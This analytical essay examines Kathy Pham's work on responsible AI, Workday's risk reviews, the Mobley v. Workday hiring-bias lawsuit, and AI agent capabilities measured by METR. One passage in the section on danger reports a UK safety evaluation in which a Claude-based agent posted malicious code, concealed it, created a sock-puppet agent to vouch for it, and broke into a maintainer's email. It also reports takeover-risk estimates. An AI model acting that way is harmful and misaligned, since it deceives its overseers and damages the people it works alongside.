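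To test whether mixed teams find more harms, researchers could give the same product to mixed teams and to teams of engineers, then compare the problems each team found and fixed before release and the time it took. Pham cites no such comparison in the essay or in her interviews with Tech Brew, TechRadar and All Tech Is Human. Darling told her that there is enough research showing that diverse teams are important, but named no studies. Pham's examples make it plausible that other experts would catch some mistakes, but they don't show how many, or how much time or money that would take.

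### How Workday decided where to use AI

Part of Pham's job at Workday was to evaluate whether AI suited a given task in the company's hiring, payroll and finance software, and how risky it would be. She told Tech Brew that AI might be good at matching patterns or analysing more text than a person could read, but that a spreadsheet or a simple database query might be better for other tasks.

Workday then rated each use as low, medium, high or unacceptable risk, on a scale based partly on the NIST framework. Scanning a receipt for an expense claim was low-risk because a mistake is fairly easy to fix. Anything that affected a person's performance rating or pay was high-risk because a mistake could hurt someone who lives from one payday to the next. Workday still allowed high-risk products, but its staff added further engineering, product and privacy practices, which Pham didn't specify.

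When Tech Brew asked what Workday considered too risky, Pham said the company had decided early on not to sell workplace surveillance technology. She also said that Workday stored its 10,000 customers' data in one cloud and could technically train AI on nearly all of it, but let customers decide which data it could use.

Two groups reviewed the work, according to TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary*. One was a responsible AI council of technology and product executives, the chief legal officer and the head of diversity, equity and inclusion. Pham said they discussed every AI use case at a high level. The other was a group of champions whom Kelly Trindel, the chief responsible AI officer, placed on all the product teams. The champions considered ethics and environmental effects while an idea was still early.

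This is close to what Pham recommends. The council could approve projects as well as advise on them, which answers part of the objection about power. But its members were executives of the company that would profit from the products, and neither interview mentions a project that the council stopped. The structure she described also didn't include job applicants. Employers buy Workday's software and applicants have to use it, which puts applicants in much the same position as the truckers in her essay.

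Taha Yasseri, who holds the Workday Chair of Technology & Society, told TechRadar that machines might be as bad as people or better, "but definitely not worse". Being no worse than people may be too low a standard in hiring, because a biased model could affect applicants at thousands of employers that use the same software, rather than at one employer as a biased recruiter does.

Pham told TechRadar that regulation has "rarely stifled innovation", because companies move fast and sometimes adopt stricter privacy and security rules than governments ask for. In the podcast, she and Goldman agreed that companies need their own AI policies because the technology changes quickly, but that government guardrails are important too. Pham presented the NIST framework as successful cooperation, since Workday had contributed to it and then used it internally. But the framework is voluntary, and the most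 serious legal challenge to Workday's hiring tools rests on much older anti-discrimination laws.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023, months before Pham joined the company. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him allege that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

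They say that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so the software may learn to favor people who resemble them. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Such a system wouldn't need data on an applicant's race. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a model could learn to mark down applicants who went there.

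Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that its responsible AI programme tests them rigorously. It also says that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. Looking only at qualifications doesn't rule out discrimination, because the college an applicant attended is both a qualification and a possible clue to race. Good test results would be much stronger evidence, but the statement includes none.

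Pham similarly told Tech Brew that a person or the customer company always makes the final choice. That is a sensible safeguard if someone looks properly at each application. But job seekers submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made about 27 million offers, according to testimony the plaintiffs cite. If a recruiter reads only the highest-ranked applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the rest, even though a person made the final choice.

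Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether a software supplier could be liable. She dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. On 12 July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday might be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly given it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

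That ruling left the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation of biased training data. One rejection had come within an hour of an application and outside business hours. She found that together these made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. She was judging whether the allegations could support a case, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

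Workday also argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In the same order she dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint didn't allege that the tools could detect those conditions. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

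On 22 June 2026 she allowed an amended disability claim, in which the plaintiffs allege that the software can use gaps in applicants' employment history as a sign of illness. She also ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

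The current dispute is about who can sue together. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a "collective" of applicants aged 40 or over, who must opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard for this approval as a "low bar". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), employers typically ask the court to break up such a group after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the judge examines it more closely. In late July 2025 Lin also kept applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024, in the collective.

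More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports its main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
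- For the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data that the two sides exchanged contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

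The second argument is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. It also affects how to read the largest number in the case, the 1.1 billion rejected applications that Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites from court filings. Those applications were rejected using Workday's software, but recruiters can reject people in that software without using AI.

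The comparison between employers is weaker. The plaintiffs' figures show about one offer for every thirteen applications in 2024, so most applicants should expect rejection or silence from any employer. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications passed the first screening, with the features on and off. It would also need separate results for particular jobs and groups, because a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still screen people out unfairly, according to Stanford research that Sellers cites.

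Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday could win them without showing that its tools are fair, because the motions concern whether so many applicants have enough in common to sue as a group.

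## The Summer Camp Test and what people should keep for themselves

Pham published a more personal essay in the business magazine Fortune the day after her essay on mixed teams. *Forget the Turing Test. AI needs to pass the Summer Camp Test* (2024) describes her search for summer camps for her three children, all under ten, to cover the eight weeks when school is out. Parents in Boston often start looking six months early. One registration site made her wait in an online queue for 47 minutes before she could get in. She wanted to hand the job to an AI assistant, but none could do it.

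The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Pham wrote that ChatGPT had come close to passing, and that technology leaders had then started predicting utopia or disaster. She advised people to worry instead when AI passes the Summer Camp Test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports that researchers largely gave up Turing's test as a formal benchmark years ago. Pham's target was therefore the excitement about fluent chatbots.

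Pham makes three claims in the essay, and each needs different evidence. She says that the AI assistants sold at the time could not arrange a summer of camps. She infers that people should be skeptical of "doomsday hysteria" about AI. She also says that companies were designing assistants for office professionals, who need them least, instead of for people like her mother, who knew little English, had little experience with technology and worked for less than the minimum wage.

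### How much of the job an agent can do now

Planning eight weeks of summer for three children means filling 24 places. With five options for each place, there are 5^24 possible schedules, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion schedules every second would need almost two years to check them all.

A scheduling program doesn't have to check them all. Suppose the only constraints are between siblings in the same week, because one parent has to drop off all three before work. Each week has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and the program can plan each week separately, so it checks 1,000 combinations in total. A budget for the whole summer connects the weeks, but the program can handle this by recording, after each week, the best plan so far for every possible amount spent. With 120 possible amounts, this takes about 120,000 small calculations, which a laptop can do in under a second.

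Software could do this long before ChatGPT. The harder parts are gathering the facts, judging which camp suits which child, and completing the registrations.

AI agents have improved most at gathering facts. They can now open dozens of websites and put dates, prices and age limits into a table, which covers most of what a parent needs from camps that publish their details. The table doesn't cover camps that give details only by phone, or Pham's question about where the children's friends are going, since the answer is usually in another parent's messages.

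The best-known figures on how much work an agent can finish come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It was about an hour in March 2025. A year later, METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the best estimate for a new model was about 12 hours. A parent might spend about that long planning a summer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, describes further rapid gains that are getting harder to measure.

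But METR's tasks are mostly software, and results on them may not carry over to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Camp registration is closer to the messier work, since websites break, camps fill up and a rejection for one week can upset the plan for another.

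A 50% success rate is also far too low for this job. If an agent completes each of the 24 bookings correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole summer right only 29% of the time. At 99% per booking, that rises only to 79%. A parent who checks the confirmations can catch many of the mistakes, but she is still doing part of the work.

Software agents can do part of the registration itself. They can easily wait 47 minutes in a queue and fill in forms. But a parent still has to hand over a bank card and the children's medical details and take responsibility for a liability waiver, and some sites block automated visitors.

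Agents remain weakest at judging whether a camp fits a child. Some of METR's recent tests depended on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from choosing a camp, so the results are only a hint. An agent also has only the information about a child that the parent has given it, and a hundred camp reviews won't show that the child hates swimming in lakes.

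Pham's first claim was right in 2024 but is now about half out of date. As of late 2026, software can do the scheduling part of the test, most of the fact-finding and, with a parent's help, some of the registration. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an agent arranged a real family's whole summer.

### Why the errand says little about danger

Pham was also right in early 2024 that AI was not about to take over the world. But AI's failure on the Summer Camp Test was weak evidence for that, and it is even weaker evidence about later years.

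An AI model can be bad at one task and excellent at another that seems harder to a person. Training works especially well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Those skills help much more with breaking into computer systems than with choosing a camp. Some of the obstacles in Pham's example have nothing to do with ability. For example, an assistant can't pay a deposit without a bank card.

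The abilities also change quickly. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, because one new model had raised the longest horizon from about five hours to 12. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

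A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent gains are in the longer range, where extra hours do mean harder tasks, so this result gives little reason to dismiss them.

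Pham later made a similar point about speed in a conversation with Kate Darling for Workday, recorded about two years after she joined the company. She called the arrival of ChatGPT an unpredictable leap and said she had never seen such a technical shift in 20 years of computer science. If such leaps are hard to predict, an assistant's limits this summer are a poor guide to what it will be able to do in two years.

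Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, takes a very different view of the risk. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain very high even if they did.

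One of his reasons is that training teaches a model to get a high score, which is different from learning to want what people want. He gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When a maintainer of the software got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

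Christiano's coin-flip estimate is his own judgment, and other researchers put the risk much lower. Naam's comparison gives some support to doubts about imminent superintelligence, and it is a better argument than Pham's because it tracks a wide range of real work over time. But the agent in Christiano's example did damage without being superintelligent. The Summer Camp Test could easily give a warning too late, after models had become dangerous in other ways. It could also give a false alarm, since an obedient agent that books camps perfectly may be no threat to anyone.

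### Who gets the help

Pham's point about her mother doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Her mother didn't have 47 minutes to wait in a queue. An agent that could do the whole job would help her only if she had a bank card, could afford the agent, could talk to it in her own language and trusted it with her bank details.

Better technology has removed some of these barriers. Chatbots now handle many languages, and basic versions are free. Speech can still be a problem. Pham told Darling that some relatives in her Vietnamese family have stronger accents that not all devices recognize, and that she teaches her children that this is "what bias looks like". A company could fix that, but it has more reason to if it expects those relatives to be customers.

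A very good agent might even make things worse for her mother. Camps have a limited number of places, so agents don't increase the number of children who can go. If well-off families use agents to register the moment a site opens, those families gain, but the places fill sooner and a parent without an agent is further back in the queue.

A city might be able to fix this without AI by running one application for all its camps, in several languages, and allocating places by lottery instead of first come, first served. A discovery sprint of the kind Pham knew from the US Digital Service could well lead to that answer. In the essay she asks for AI built to solve real problems, from camp logistics to drug research, but doesn't consider whether camps could simplify the logistics.

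Pham supports this claim with her mother's experience and gives no figures on who uses assistants or what for. Researchers could test it by comparing how many low-income and high-income families get the camp places they want, with and without an agent. Pham was then working in AI for large employers, which fits her complaint about where the industry's effort was going.

### From what AI can do to what it should do

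In 2018, several years before the essay, Pham co-founded ai-in-the-loop with a historian of AI, a designer and a software engineer while she was a fellow in a programme run by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard. The name reverses "human in the loop", the usual term for an AI system that relies on people for some of its inputs or checks. The founders wanted people to run the process and bring in AI where it helped. In the summer camp case, a human-in-the-loop agent would plan everything for the parent to approve. With AI in the loop, the parent would plan and use the software for particular jobs, such as checking whether two camps overlap.

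The original project was more political than this suggests. Its founders wanted AI to support community leaders and activists, with the people most affected by "systemic oppression" in charge. They offered training in two sessions. In the first, engineers and designers learned how to build technology with communities and earn activists' trust, while the activists separately learned how AI algorithms work and affect society. In the second, the two groups met to get to know each other and think of projects. The project's site doesn't list any resulting tools.

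Harvard Kennedy School's biography of Pham now summarises the idea as asking how AI can fit into people's lives, rather than how people can fit around AI. This version is easier for a company to adopt, but it leaves out who is in charge. An employer could say that its software fits into workers' lives without giving them any say over it.

Speaking with Darling, Pham said that a horse or a machine is better than a person at some tasks, and that a language model can get through 80 books overnight. But she also described wanting to keep certain parts of a job for herself. If people kept only the tasks they did better than a machine, their share would shrink every time the machines improved, whereas someone who keeps a task because she values doing it can go on doing it however good the machine gets.

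Her current lab, Agents of Purpose, is based on that second reason. Its Capability, Agency, Purpose framework covers what AI can do, what people should still choose to do themselves, and why. Very little of it is public, and the lab doesn't seem to have published anything yet. Her Harvard biography describes the framework in one sentence and says she is writing a book on these ideas. Her Mind the Product speaker page names the lab without explaining its work.

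Kathy Pham's website lists her talk "Should AI Read Bedtime Stories to Our Kids?" under "TED", in a section that still contains placeholder text. TEDxNewEngland's speaker page gives her subject as "Purposeful Agency", which is probably the same talk. There seems to be no public recording or transcript, so her answer to the title's question is unknown. Readers can still apply the framework's three questions to it.

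Whether AI is capable is the easy question, because it can already make up a story and read it aloud. A parent wrote in The Markup (2023) that their three-year-old had asked for a "chat story" from the phone about six months earlier, around the time ChatGPT came out.

Agency is harder because several people are choosing. The child may want the phone, while the parent may want to read or may be exhausted. The company that makes the device also has its own interests. Darling told Pham that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had offered her children a $2.99 upgrade to a joke feature. Pham, who had worked at the consumer regulator, replied that companies have a responsibility not to make extra purchases so easy. She also worries about what children learn from talking to machines. When her children shouted at a device for playing the wrong song, she told them to stop, in case they began to speak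 to people that way.

The answer about purpose depends on what the parent thinks a bedtime story is for. AI can provide an endless supply of stories if the purpose is mainly to hear new words and plots, but a recording defeats the point if the purpose is to spend time together, even if the story and the voice are better. At a Brookings (2026) event on young children, one speaker argued that imaginative play and human interaction shape the brain during limited periods of early childhood. This is a reason to protect time with parents in general, but it doesn't show that an occasional AI story does harm. A parent could also use AI to invent a story and read it aloud herself, which would be AI in the loop in Pham's later sense.

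Other people are working on similar questions. In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Alex Tamkin, who works on the social effects of AI at Anthropic, called human agency an under-invested research area. The *Science* article that CHIA describes proposes judging AI partly by whether it empowers the people who work with it or makes them over-reliant and less skilled. It also raises the question of whether a use of AI is good for society as a whole. Pham's framework, as published, has no separate question about that.

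People don't all have the same choices. A parent who is home every evening can decide to tell the bedtime story herself. A mother who works nights may use the AI because her child would otherwise get no story, and asking what she should do herself doesn't change her work schedule.
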